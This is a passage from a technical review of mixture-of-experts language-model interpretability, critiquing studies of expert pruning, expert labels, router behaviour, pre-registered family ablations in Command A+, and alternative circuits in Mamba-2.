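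None of the 60 combinations passed. Every *d* was below 0.23, which is nearly the same result, because with 200 positions *d* must reach about 0.22 to pass the t-test. The 95% intervals extend about 0.14 either side of each estimate, so many include both zero and 0.2. Engmann and colleagues therefore claim only that no statistic had a reliably positive effect, not that the effects are zero.

They also say that the signs of the effects are inconsistent across layers, as chance would produce. This fits some of the four statistics better than others. For activation size, the effect was positive in 14 of 15 combinations, with an average *d* of about 0.065. This could be a weak real effect, although the combinations may not be independent, and choosing the most consistent statistic after seeing the results makes such a pattern more likely to appear by chance. Detecting an effect of that size in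 a single combination would take about 1,900 positions, even without the correction. Even if the effect is real, activation size would be a poor guide to which expert matters for a particular token.

As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by their routing weights for the token in question instead of by an average over many tokens. They count one resulting effect as significant, at OLMoE's last layer, and argue that it shows the experiment was sensitive enough to find an effect. However, this effect closely resembles a result that they rejected.

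| Ranking and layer | *d* | 95% interval | t-test *p* | Corrected threshold | Wilcoxon *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token's own routing weight, OLMoE, last layer | 0.231 | 0.09 to 0.37 | 0.0013 | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| Variation in activations, Qwen, last layer | 0.222 | 0.08 to 0.36 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.036 |

Both results pass the t-test, but they pass the Wilcoxon test only at a threshold of 0.05, not at the corrected threshold. The control's average *d* over all 15 layers was about 0.08, barely higher than the average for activation size, so the control is weak evidence that the method can detect a good ranking. A better positive control would use a ranking that is correct by design, such as one based on the experts' measured ablation effects with some noise added.

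### Why almost any ranking looks adequate

Pruning works even though the four statistics are poor guides. Engmann and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. In OLMoE, they removed the active experts with the highest routing weights, one layer at a time, at 500 token positions. The table shows the average rise in loss, in nats.

| Layer | 1 of 8 removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
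| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

At the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats, which is equivalent to the probability of the correct token falling from 50% to 46%. At the last layer, the increase was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 32%.

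An engineer who removes the lowest-ranked experts from one layer and finds that the model still works has not shown that the ranking is good. The reverse ranking would probably have looked almost as good, since even removing the experts with the highest weights did little harm. The result supports the ranking only if removing the lowest-ranked experts does less harm than removing the same number of random experts. Redundancy plausibly explains why pruning works, but Engmann and colleagues damaged only one layer at a time. Pruning usually affects many layers, where small losses could add up.

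The averages also hide large effects at a small share of positions. Even with seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats at every tested layer. But at the last layer, loss rose by at least 2.6 nats at the worst-affected 5% of positions, which means that the probability of the right token fell to about 7% of its original value or less. An expert can therefore be dispensable for most tokens but essential for a few, as one would expect of a specialist. A test on 200 positions of general text could easily miss this. The audit also doesn't compare a task A with a task B, so it can't show whether experts are specialised.

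Whether removing experts looks harmless also depends on the text used to test it. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) pruned the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer. In each of the two, they kept only the 12 experts that the model had used most on one hand-written paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially when they included the answers that followed the prompts. Testing only on prompts would have made the other 20 experts in each layer look unnecessary.

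Engmann and colleagues' test also leaves out the simplest reason for pruning rarely selected experts. The total harm from removing an expert depends on both how much the model loses each time the expert is missing and how often the router would have selected it. Suppose two experts each reduce the loss by 0.01 nats on tokens where they are active, but the router selects one for 20% of tokens and the other for 1%. Removing the first raises the average loss by 0.002 nats per token, and removing the second raises it by 0.0001. Selection frequency ranks the two correctly, although it would fail a test that compares them only on tokens where both are active.

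Engmann and colleagues accept that their results don't show pruning fails in practice. They removed one expert at one position, but engineers remove experts permanently and usually retrain the model afterwards. After permanent removal, the router can also select a replacement. All three models activate only 7% to 12.5% of their experts per token, so the statistics might work better in models with a few large experts.

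### How much a routing pattern can tell

Wang and colleagues examine why the router selects particular experts. The router scores an expert by multiplying that expert's row of weights, **w**, by the token's hidden state. An expert's scores for two tokens with hidden states **h**₁ and **h**₂ therefore differ by **w**·(**h**₁ − **h**₂), which can't exceed the length of **w** times the distance between the hidden states. Tokens with nearly the same hidden state get nearly the same scores, and usually the same experts. In this sense, specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, which the router only divides among the experts.

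Measurements in five models agreed with this argument. The paper's abstract goes further, calling similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use. The measurements contradict the claim of necessity, since tokens with very different hidden states sometimes got similar scores. This happens when the hidden states differ mainly in directions that don't affect routing.

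Load balancing can make a router's choice of experts insensitive to a direction in the hidden state. If every hidden state contains the same component, that component favours the same experts for every token, which the load-balancing loss penalises. Training therefore pushes the router towards weights with which the shared component raises every expert's score equally, leaving the ranking unchanged. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, but not in a model trained without a load-balancing loss.

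They then tried to interpret the routing patterns. They took solutions that 60 different models had written to 30 mathematics competition questions, and compared the experts used for each solution. For each one, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. These sets overlapped by about 60% when two models had solved the same question, and by a similar amount when one model had solved two different questions. The overlap was greater when the same model had solved the same question twice.

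The router therefore seems to respond about as much to how a solution is written as to which problem it solves, so it is hard to identify the problem from the list of selected experts. But every text in the comparison was a solution to a mathematics question, so the result doesn't rule out experts that specialize in mathematics.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are much more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They think experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. For each expert, they collected the text snippets in which its output, multiplied by its routing weight, was largest. A language model read 20 of these and wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. Another language model used the label to judge 10 further snippets from the same collection and 10 from other experts' collections.

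They scored the labels by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). The judge picked the snippets that seemed to fit each label. Precision (P) is the share of those picks that belonged to the expert, and recall (R) is the share of the expert's snippets that the judge picked. They did this for every expert in 14 layers across three models, and most labels scored above 0.8.

These scores are less impressive than they look. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.67, because half the snippets were positive. More importantly, each expert's positive snippets all came from its 40 strongest examples in a sample of two million tokens, so a label can fit them perfectly without describing what the expert usually does.

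Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested labels on ordinary use, drawing positive passages from all those in which the router had selected the expert. Only 15% of the test passages were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.26. Their version of Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.31 in OLMoE and 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b. These scores aren't directly comparable with Herbst and colleagues' own, because the judge in *RouterInterp* was also stricter about what counted as a match. Still, a label based on an expert's strongest examples seems to miss much of what the expert processes.

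Lasy and colleagues think one label can't describe an expert because each expert handles many small, unrelated domains. To find these domains, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a hidden state as a few active features out of tens of thousands. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the router's choice of each expert and kept the 20 that contributed most for each expert. They then grouped written descriptions of the features by meaning into about 50 clusters.

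If an expert served a single domain, all 20 of its features should be in one cluster. If its features were a random selection, they would occupy about 16.6 clusters. On average, an expert's features occupied 10.8 clusters in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. One expert, for example, responded both to a kind of instruction in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

The experts are therefore far from having one topic each, although their features are more related than those in a random set. They may be less related than the gap between 11 and 16.6 suggests, because the random figure assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal clusters would lower it. However, predicting exactly one cluster is strict, since a broad subject such as medicine could reasonably occupy several. Descriptions based on many features scored 0.60 in OLMoE and 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b, which was better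 than the single labels but left much of the routing unexplained.

This experiment concerns what makes the router select an expert, which may differ from what the expert does. Herbst and colleagues compared the two by grouping the vocabulary into clusters. For each expert, they scored from 0 to 1 how far its input tokens differed from the layer's average, and did the same for the tokens its output made more likely. With 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert scored 0.07 for its inputs and 0.35 for its outputs, so it received a fairly ordinary mixture of tokens but favoured an unusually narrow set of continuations. Another expert, which handled fragments of Asian and African names, scored higher for its inputs (0.18) than for its outputs (0.13).

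Lasy and colleagues likewise suggest that unrelated inputs might need similar processing. If so, an expert could perform a coherent function even when the tokens it receives look unrelated.

### Direct contributions and real interventions

For further evidence, reported under the heading "Causal Attribution", Herbst and colleagues chose 10 experts in each of three OLMoE layers and generated 20 prompts per expert from its label. Each prompt had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

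They then used direct logit attribution to calculate how much each expert in the layer added directly to the target word's score. This method treats the score as approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components. In most cases, the chosen expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the eight largest. Being the largest contributor is better evidence than being in the top eight. OLMoE activates only eight experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so a top-eight rank shows little more than that the router selected the expert.

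On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select the chosen expert 80% of the time. The figure for an average expert would be 87.5%, so the chosen experts were not unusually inactive. Still, the difference between these prompts and the experts' own prompts suggests that the labels predict when the router selects an expert.

None of this is a causal test in the sense used here, because Herbst and colleagues did not change the network. Suppose an expert directly adds 2 points to the score for "room". Removing the expert might leave the score unchanged, if a later layer supplies the missing 2 points, or lower it by more than 2, if later layers relied on the expert's output. Measuring direct contributions misses both effects. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking expert labels with ablations.

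Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, did intervene, but in a much smaller and less typical model, with about 80 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 tiny experts each. Each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction back. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

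Ternovtsii and Bilak labelled each expert by the words its output made more likely. About 15% of the experts were clear specialists, for instance in words about time, while about 65% had moderately mixed roles. The researchers then gave the model prompts relevant to one labelled expert's category and prevented the router from selecting that expert.

| Labelled category | Change in probability of the category's words | Change when blocking a random expert |
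|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Geography | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Number words | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Connecting words such as "moreover" | −0.4% | 0.0% |

The first two results are causal effects on the labelled category. The other two experts had almost no effect because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Rare selection also makes the random baseline too easy to beat. The model uses about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token, so a random expert is almost always inactive, and blocking an inactive expert changes nothing. A fairer comparison would block a random expert that was active on the same prompt.

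In another test, they rewrote the geography expert's output direction, which reduced the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. They also pushed the router towards a time expert on 44 prompts, and the probability of words about time rose by a median of 321%. Pushing the router, like patching a dormant direction, gives researchers control of the output but doesn't show that the model normally relies on the expert for those prompts.

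### Where the papers really conflict

The disagreement is smaller than Wang and colleagues' title suggests. They regard specialisation as essential to these models' efficiency, and deny only that it has to follow categories people recognise. Their argument about hidden states is also compatible with narrow experts. If tokens inside formulas have similar hidden states, the router will tend to send them to the same experts, and one of those experts can learn to close brackets.

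Ternovtsii and Bilak's result does not contradict the 60 failed tests either. Ternovtsii and Bilak chose prompts that suited particular experts and measured one category of words, while Engmann and colleagues averaged the loss over general text. A tiny expert that writes in only one direction also has less capacity for several jobs than a full-sized one. Even so, most experts in the small model had mixed roles, which fits Lasy and colleagues' account better than the idea that every expert has one job.

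Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues, who both studied OLMoE's last layer, have a more substantial disagreement about whether a single description can capture an expert. The evidence favours Lasy and colleagues when the full range of tokens an expert receives is considered. A narrow label may still correctly describe an expert's largest contributions, or an operation it performs on many kinds of input.

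Lasy and colleagues apply the same distinction to causal results. They cite work in which engineers removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code, and other work in which disabling a few experts switched a model's safety refusals on or off. Such results show that the experts take part in a task. To show that they serve that task more than other tasks, researchers also need to measure how the same changes affect the other tasks.

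For the LaTeX expert, this would mean removing it and comparing how much performance drops on formulas with how much it drops on the other texts for which the router selects it. Researchers should also remove other experts that are active on the same tokens, for comparison. If several experts share a function, removing one may have little effect, so researchers might need to remove a whole group, as a study of the model Command A+ did.

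## A pre-registered ablation test whose verdict changed with the measurement

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, removed experts in groups of 16 from Command A+, a large language model Cohere released in May 2026. Each of its 32 layers has one shared expert and 128 others, of which the router selects 8 per token. Salomone et al. concluded that only one of the six groups they tested, the one for Arabic, is a robust module. Whether the other five groups looked modular depended on the text, the measure and the statistical rule.

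### Six families and a two-part rule

Salomone and colleagues first ran labelled text from six categories (mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) through the model and recorded the router's choices. For each category, they picked the 16 experts with the highest lift, which measures how much more strongly the router favours an expert for that category than for text in general. They call each set a family. They pre-registered the families by recording them before removing anything, so they couldn't swap in better experts after seeing the results.

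To remove a family, they set its experts' scores to minus infinity in every layer, so the router had to choose from the other 112 experts. A family therefore counts as important in this test only if the replacement experts can't perform its function.

They then measured the rise in the model's loss on each category. Let E_on be the rise on the family's own category, and E_off the largest rise on any other category in the same domain. Languages are compared only with languages, and capabilities only with capabilities. A family counts as a module if

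E_on > μ + 2σ and E_off ≤ E_on/3

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rise after removing 16 random experts, estimated from about ten random draws. Removing random experts can itself do harm. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that it had a "non-negligible impact" on a model's answers.

Removing the Arabic family raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats per token, so the probability of the correct token fell to about a sixth of its previous value on average. The limit from random removal was 0.64, so Arabic passes the first part. The largest off-target effect was 0.43, on English. This is below 0.60, one third of the effect on Arabic, so Arabic passes the second part too.

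For Spanish, the on-target effect was 1.29 and the random limit was 0.58. One third of 1.29 is 0.43, and the worst off-target effect, on Arabic, was also 0.43, but Spanish passes by 0.002 nats when the values are not rounded. For code, the on-target effect was 0.49 and the random limit was 0.08. One third of 0.49 is about 0.16, and the effect on mathematics was 0.17, so code fails, by 0.009 nats before rounding.

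| Family | Effect on own category (95% interval) | Random limit | Worst off-target effect | Off-target ÷ own | First rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73 to 1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23 to 1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59 to 0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | fail | fail |
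| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33 to 0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39 to 0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | fail | fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | 0.19 | not given | – | fail | fail |

### From three modules to one

The stricter rule accounts for uncertainty in the effects. Salomone and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating each effect on many random resamples of the test items. Under this rule, the lower end of the on-target interval must exceed the random limit, and the upper end of the off-target interval must be less than one third of the lower end of the on-target interval.

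For Arabic, the lower end is 1.73, well above 0.64, and one third of 1.73 is 0.577. The paper reports that Arabic passes but doesn't give the upper end for the off-target effect, which is estimated at 0.43. Arabic would fail only if that upper end were about 0.15 above the estimate. The on-target interval extends only 0.07 below its own estimate, so Arabic seems to pass comfortably.

Spanish fails even before uncertainty is considered, because its off-target effect of 0.43 is more than one third of its on-target effect of 1.23, which is 0.41. Mathematics has a lower ratio than Arabic, but its effects are small compared with their uncertainty. Its off-target effect of 0.08 is below one third of its on-target effect of 0.33, which is 0.11, so it fails only because the interval around 0.08 reaches 0.11.

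The rule accepts only families that clearly pass, so failing it isn't evidence that a family lacks selectivity. Showing that would require the lower end of the off-target interval to be above one third of the upper end of the on-target interval. For Spanish, mathematics and code, one third of the upper end is 0.45, 0.14 and 0.20. Each family's off-target estimate is below its threshold, so none of them clearly fails. Chinese almost certainly does, because its off-target effect was 0.37 and its threshold is 0.22, one third of 0.67. General reasoning clearly fails the first part of the rule, because its whole interval lies below the random limit. A fairer count would therefore be one pass, two failures and three undecided.

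The stricter rule also assumes that both errors go the wrong way at once. A test using a single interval for the margin, E_on/3 − E_off, would be less strict, and mathematics might pass it.

Salomone and colleagues pre-registered only the first rule, under which three of the six families pass. Their headline count of one comes from the second, stricter rule. The paper's title says that apparent modularity "mostly dissolves", and the stricter rule makes that claim look better supported than the pre-registered rule does. A stricter rule would be a sensible precaution if the paper claimed to have found modules.

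### Spanish on two corpora

The figures for languages in the table come from Wikipedia articles. Salomone and colleagues had also tested the language families on FLoRes-200, a set of passages translated into many languages. The Spanish family was clearly selective on those passages, but on Wikipedia removing it harmed Arabic enough to put Spanish at the threshold.

They describe this as Spanish bleeding into Arabic, and note that the two families share 2 of their 16 experts. In their results, they say they haven't isolated whether the shared experts cause the harm, but in their discussion they say Spanish fails because of them. The overlap is weak evidence for this, because two groups of 16 chosen at random from 128 experts would share 2 on average (16 × 16/128). A better test would be to remove only the two shared experts, then only the other 14.

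The harm to Arabic may not reflect any special connection with Spanish. Removing the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, below the random limit of 0.64, so removing 16 random experts could easily do as much harm. The result therefore doesn't suggest that the family contains experts that are unusually important for Arabic. The family is still not perfectly selective, because removing a perfect module for Spanish would leave Arabic unharmed.

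A margin of 0.002 nats can also depend on how the model splits text into tokens, because the losses are averages per token and languages need different numbers of tokens to express the same content. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that the model's new tokeniser is 20% more efficient for Arabic than the old one. If a passage takes just 1% more tokens in Arabic than in Spanish, measuring harm per passage instead of per token would make Spanish fail.

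The Spanish result changed again when Salomone and colleagues repeated the ablations at full precision. They had used a compressed version of Command A+ in which only the experts use 4-bit numbers, according to Cohere Labs' model card *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*. Such coarse rounding might blur the differences between experts and make real modules look unselective. In the 16-bit version, the effect of ablating the Arabic family on Arabic was 1.81 nats, compared with 1.80 before, and Arabic was again the only family to pass the stricter rule. The other effects changed by at most a few hundredths of a nat, but Spanish went from passing the first rule by 0.002 to failing it by 0.015, which reduced the number of families passing that rule from three to two.

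The rerun makes compression an unlikely explanation for the negative results. But it used the same families and texts, so it doesn't test whether other texts would give the same verdicts.

### Mathematics and code under different measures

For mathematics and code, the verdict depends on what counts as harm. Salomone and colleagues measured accuracy on the standard tests MATH-500 (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU-Pro (general reasoning). They also measured the loss on the problem text and on correct solutions.

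| Family removed | Measure | Effect on own category | Off-target effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Accuracy | 16 points | 11 points (general) | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Loss on correct solutions | 0.37 nats | 0.08 nats (general) | 0.22 |
| Code | Accuracy | 0 points | – | – |
| Code | Loss on problem text | 1.29 nats | 0.62 nats (mathematics) | 0.48 |
| Code | Loss on correct solutions | 0.49 nats | 0.17 nats (mathematics) | 0.35 |

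Removing the mathematics family lowers accuracy on general reasoning more than two thirds as much as it lowers accuracy on mathematics, so the family is not selective by that measure. It is the most selective of the six families when the measure is the loss on correct solutions.

Salomone and colleagues explain this by shared reasoning. The model may have to work through several steps to answer a general question correctly, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. They measured the loss on a solution by giving the model the correct text up to each token and recording how well it predicted the next one, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes. The general-reasoning solutions were also only short answers, so the measure required little reasoning. The explanation is plausible but relies on small accuracy samples.

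There were only 25 mathematics questions, so the 16-point drop is a net loss of four correct answers. Even if no answers changed from wrong to right, the probability of all four changes going in the same direction would be 12.5% if both directions were equally likely. The corresponding drop in general reasoning was about 9 answers out of 80.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that common methods give intervals that are too narrow for samples this small. In their simulations, standard 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 6% to 35% for four losses in 25. Even the failure on accuracy isn't certain, because if the true drop in mathematics were above 33 points, an 11-point drop in general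 reasoning would be less than a third of it and the family would pass.

Their simulations concern answers scored right or wrong, so they apply less directly to the bootstrap intervals that Salomone and colleagues computed for losses, using 80 to 150 items per category.

The code result is harder to interpret. Removing the code family made code much less predictable to the model but didn't change its score on 60 HumanEval programming problems. One possible reason is that HumanEval accepts any program that works, so a damaged model might assign a low probability to the reference solution but still pass with a different program. Another is that other experts can make up for the loss. But even if no individual result changed, a sample of 60 can't rule out a true drop of up to about 6 points, and Salomone and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show the experts are dispensable. The evidence supports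 the claim that the code family helps the model predict code, but not that the model needs it to program.

The measures disagree much more in a different model. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics questions in several languages. When they removed the experts in late layers that the router used mainly for French, accuracy on French questions rose by 1.6 points, but the share of answers in French fell from 88% to 3.6%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the experts were useless, although the model needed them to answer in French. Neither measure is more correct here, because one tests whether the model solves the problem and the other tests which language it answers in.

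Some causal results stay the same when the method changes. Han and colleagues replaced neurons' activations in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in three different ways and found the same modular pattern each time. They varied the ablation, whereas Salomone and colleagues kept the ablation the same and varied the text and the measure.

### What the controls tested

Salomone and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B as a positive control. It also has 128 experts per layer and selects 8 per token. Earlier work had reported that it uses separate experts for languages and tasks. They say the control confirms that their method detects modularity when it is present.

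Their reported result concerns only routing. For each pair of categories, they compared the sets of top experts using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of experts in both sets by the number in either. In Qwen3, the index was 0.60 between languages and 0.19 between languages and tasks, a gap of 0.41. In Command A+, it was 0.49 between languages and 0.40 between languages and capabilities, a gap of 0.09. These top sets must differ from the families removed in the ablation, since the index between the Spanish and Arabic families was only 0.067.

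This shows that the first step, mapping the router's choices, can detect separation. The paper doesn't report removing any experts from Qwen3, so the control doesn't test the ablation, the random limit or the one-third rule, which are the steps that produced the negative verdicts. The method could pass this control even if its ablation step couldn't detect a real module.

The earlier work is also a weak basis for a causal control. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how often the router selected each expert on different kinds of text. They called an expert specialised for a kind of text if the router selected it at least 30 percentage points more often there than on ordinary English text. They found no expert specialised for both a task and a non-English language. This result comes only from routing records, and it too depends on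 a threshold. It also combines all the non-English languages, so it doesn't show that Qwen3 has a separate family of experts for each one. When they switched experts off, performance never improved, and how much it fell depended on the layer.

Chen and colleagues' results would make a better control. When they removed the experts that Qwen3 used mainly for Swahili in its early layers, accuracy on Swahili questions fell from 54.8% to 6.8%, while average accuracy in the other languages fell by 1.6 points. If Salomone and colleagues' rule didn't classify these experts as a module, the rule would probably be wrong. The choice of language matters, because removing the early-layer experts for Spanish lowered accuracy on Spanish questions by only 0.4 points.

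Salomone and colleagues may not have chosen experts separately in each layer, as Chen and colleagues did. They identify the two experts shared by Spanish and Arabic only by number, 30 and 86, and say that they masked each family in every layer. This suggests that a family is the same 16 numbers throughout the network. But expert 30 in one layer has no special connection with expert 30 in the next, so a family chosen this way could contain a Spanish specialist in one layer and unrelated experts in many others, which would increase its off-target effects. The failures would then rule out only these six families, and Command A+ could still have better ones.

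Another possible positive control is Ai2's *EMO* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model trained to develop modules. According to Ai2, it can do a given task nearly as well with 12.5% of its experts as with all of them. That is the same fraction as 16 out of 128, although keeping only a group of experts tests something different from removing that group.

The study has no negative control, as Salomone and colleagues acknowledge. One possible control is to divide similar articles into arbitrary categories, choose a family of experts for each and apply the same rule. If some of these families passed, the Arabic result would be less impressive.

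The small number of random draws is a less serious problem. If a family were just another random group, its effect would have about a 9% chance of being larger than all ten random effects. Salomone and colleagues call their limit a noise band rather than a calibrated significance test. But the Arabic effect is nearly three times the limit, and most of the disputed families fail on selectivity rather than on this part of the rule.

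### Near misses and degrees of modularity

Under the pre-registered rule, missing by 0.009 nats is a failure. Fixing the threshold would be pointless if researchers could excuse a near miss after seeing it. The miss refutes the prediction that the off-target effect of removing the code family would be at most a third of the on-target effect. It doesn't show that the family is unspecialised, or that code and Spanish are different kinds of family. Their ratios of off-target to on-target effect are close, at 0.35 for code and 0.33 for Spanish.

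Nothing in the idea of a module requires a limit of one third, and a different limit could lead to a very different conclusion from the same measurements. None of the families would pass the first rule with a limit of one fifth, two would pass at one quarter, three at one third and four at one half.

The evidence is much stronger for the weaker claim that a part serves one task more than others. In the table of losses, removing any family except general reasoning raised the loss more on its own category than on any other in its domain, and by more than the random limit. Spanish and Arabic form a double dissociation. Removing the Arabic family raised the loss by 1.80 on Arabic and by at most 0.43 on Spanish, while removing the Spanish family raised it by 0.43 on Arabic and 1.29 on Spanish. Mathematics and code show the same pattern on correct solutions.

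But passing the one-third rule doesn't mean that the other tasks are unaffected. When Salomone and colleagues removed the Arabic family, the loss on English rose by 0.43 nats, so the probability of the correct English token fell by about a third on average. Someone who wanted to remove Arabic without affecting English would find this unacceptable.

These results are better described by degrees of modularity than by a division into modules and non-modules. Researchers should report the ratio with its interval, and use a threshold only when a purpose requires one. Claims about degree can still be refuted. General reasoning did no better than random experts, and a larger accuracy test could refute a claim that the mathematics family is highly selective.

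### A module for Arabic or for its script

Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share computations. Chinese also has a distinctive script, yet it has the highest ratio in the table. They accept that they can't explain what is special about Arabic from only one successful family.

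Testing Persian and Urdu would help separate script from language, because both use scripts derived from Arabic and Cohere Labs lists both among the model's 48 training languages. If removing the Arabic family harmed them as much as it harmed Arabic, the family would be tied more to the script than to the language. The effects of removing it on mathematics and code also matter, because the one-third rule compares Arabic only with other languages.

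## Different parts of a network that pass the same causal test

Salomone and colleagues chose each of their families of experts by one statistic, lift. The Arabic family passed their test, but a different statistic might have picked 16 other experts that would also have passed. A successful ablation shows that the chosen part contributes to the task, but not that it can do the task alone or that no other part does the same job.

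### Mattering, sufficing and being the only part

These are three separate claims, and different results refute them.

| Claim about part S | Test | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| S matters | Remove S | The harm is no greater than from random parts of the same size |
| S suffices | Remove everything except S | The network fails at the task |
| S is the only locus | Repeat the test that supported S on other parts | A part outside S passes too |

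Suppose two parts of a network each add 3 points to the score of the right answer, and the network gives that answer if the total reaches 5. Removing either part makes the network fail, so both matter, but neither is enough on its own. If the network needs only 2 points, removing one part changes nothing because the other is enough, so neither seems to matter. In both versions, neither part is the only locus.

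### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a successful ablation had found the only locus in Mamba-2, a state-space language model. Most language models look back at all the earlier tokens to process a new one. A state-space model instead carries forward a compressed summary of the text so far, called its state, and updates it at every token. A gate controls how strongly each token writes into the state. At a high value, the token largely overwrites the state, and at a low value, the old state persists. Mamba-2 divides each layer into heads, each with one gate. The 2.7-billion-parameter version has 5,120 heads in total, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version has 3,072.

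The gates open unusually wide at boundaries in the text, such as newlines and the marker at the start of a document. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink. To find the heads responsible, they recorded how each gate responded to four kinds of token. They put a head in set A if it responded strongly to the start marker and to none of the other three kinds, which gave 254 heads in the larger model. Set B contained the same number of heads, those with the highest activation.

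The two sets shared 13 heads, a Jaccard index of 13/495, or 0.03. Two random sets of 254 heads would also share about 13 (254 × 254/5,120). The overlap may be small partly because the rule for set A excludes heads that respond to several kinds of token, as the most active heads may often do.

Jiang and Zhang then zeroed the output of each set of heads and measured the rise in loss on the first eight tokens after the start marker, and separately on newlines. As a null baseline, they removed 30 random sets of the same size. The table shows the rise in loss for each chosen set minus the average rise for the random sets, in nats. A negative number means that removing the chosen heads raised the loss less than removing random ones did on average.

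| Model and target | Set A | Set B | Shared heads only | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after start marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | 1.02 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | 1.21 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after start marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.26 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 3.40 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In every row, ablating either set has an effect, and set B's effect is at least as large as set A's. A researcher who tested only set A would have seen the ablation succeed without learning that another set would pass the same test.

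The results are less consistent in the columns that exclude the shared heads. Removing the rest of set A and removing the rest of set B each did more harm than removing random heads in only one row, newlines in the larger model. In each of the other rows, one of the two remainders did no more harm than random heads. The claim that set A is the only locus still fails in three of the four rows, because heads outside it mattered on their own. The evidence against the claim is weaker for predictions after the start marker in the larger model, where the heads found only in set B had no effect of their own, although removing them together with the 13 shared heads did more harm than removing the 13 alone.

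Jiang and Zhang pre-registered their main experiments but added this comparison during revision, using only Wikipedia text. The effect sizes also depend on the random sets. In another analysis, set A's effect on newlines in the smaller model was 3.11 nats instead of 1.76, mostly because the random sets did less harm.

### Similar responses and different effects

Which task depended more on set A's heads varied with the text, as it did for Salomone and colleagues' Spanish family. On Wikipedia text, removing the heads from the larger model raised the loss by 1.73 nats on predictions after the start marker and by 7.32 on newlines, even though the heads responded to the start marker and not to newlines. On a more varied collection of texts, the rises were 2.39 after the start marker and 1.64 on newlines.

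The gate signal used to select these heads also seems to contribute little to their effect. When Jiang and Zhang altered the gates' input in the same heads, the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats. But this intervention left a learned part of each gate's value in place, so it doesn't show that the gates are unimportant.

They also studied heads that respond strongly to exactly two of the four kinds of token, which make up over a third of the larger model's heads. They listed each head's average response to start markers and its average response to newlines, then compared the two lists by cosine similarity:

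cos(**a**, **b**) = **a**·**b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other. It was 0.89 for the dual-response heads and 0.54 for set A. This difference is weak evidence that the dual-response heads are a distinct group that treats start markers and newlines alike, because random sets matched for size and depth scored 0.86, and heads that responded to three or more kinds of token scored 0.91. Lists of mostly positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity. For example, (2, 1) and (1, 2) score 0.8.

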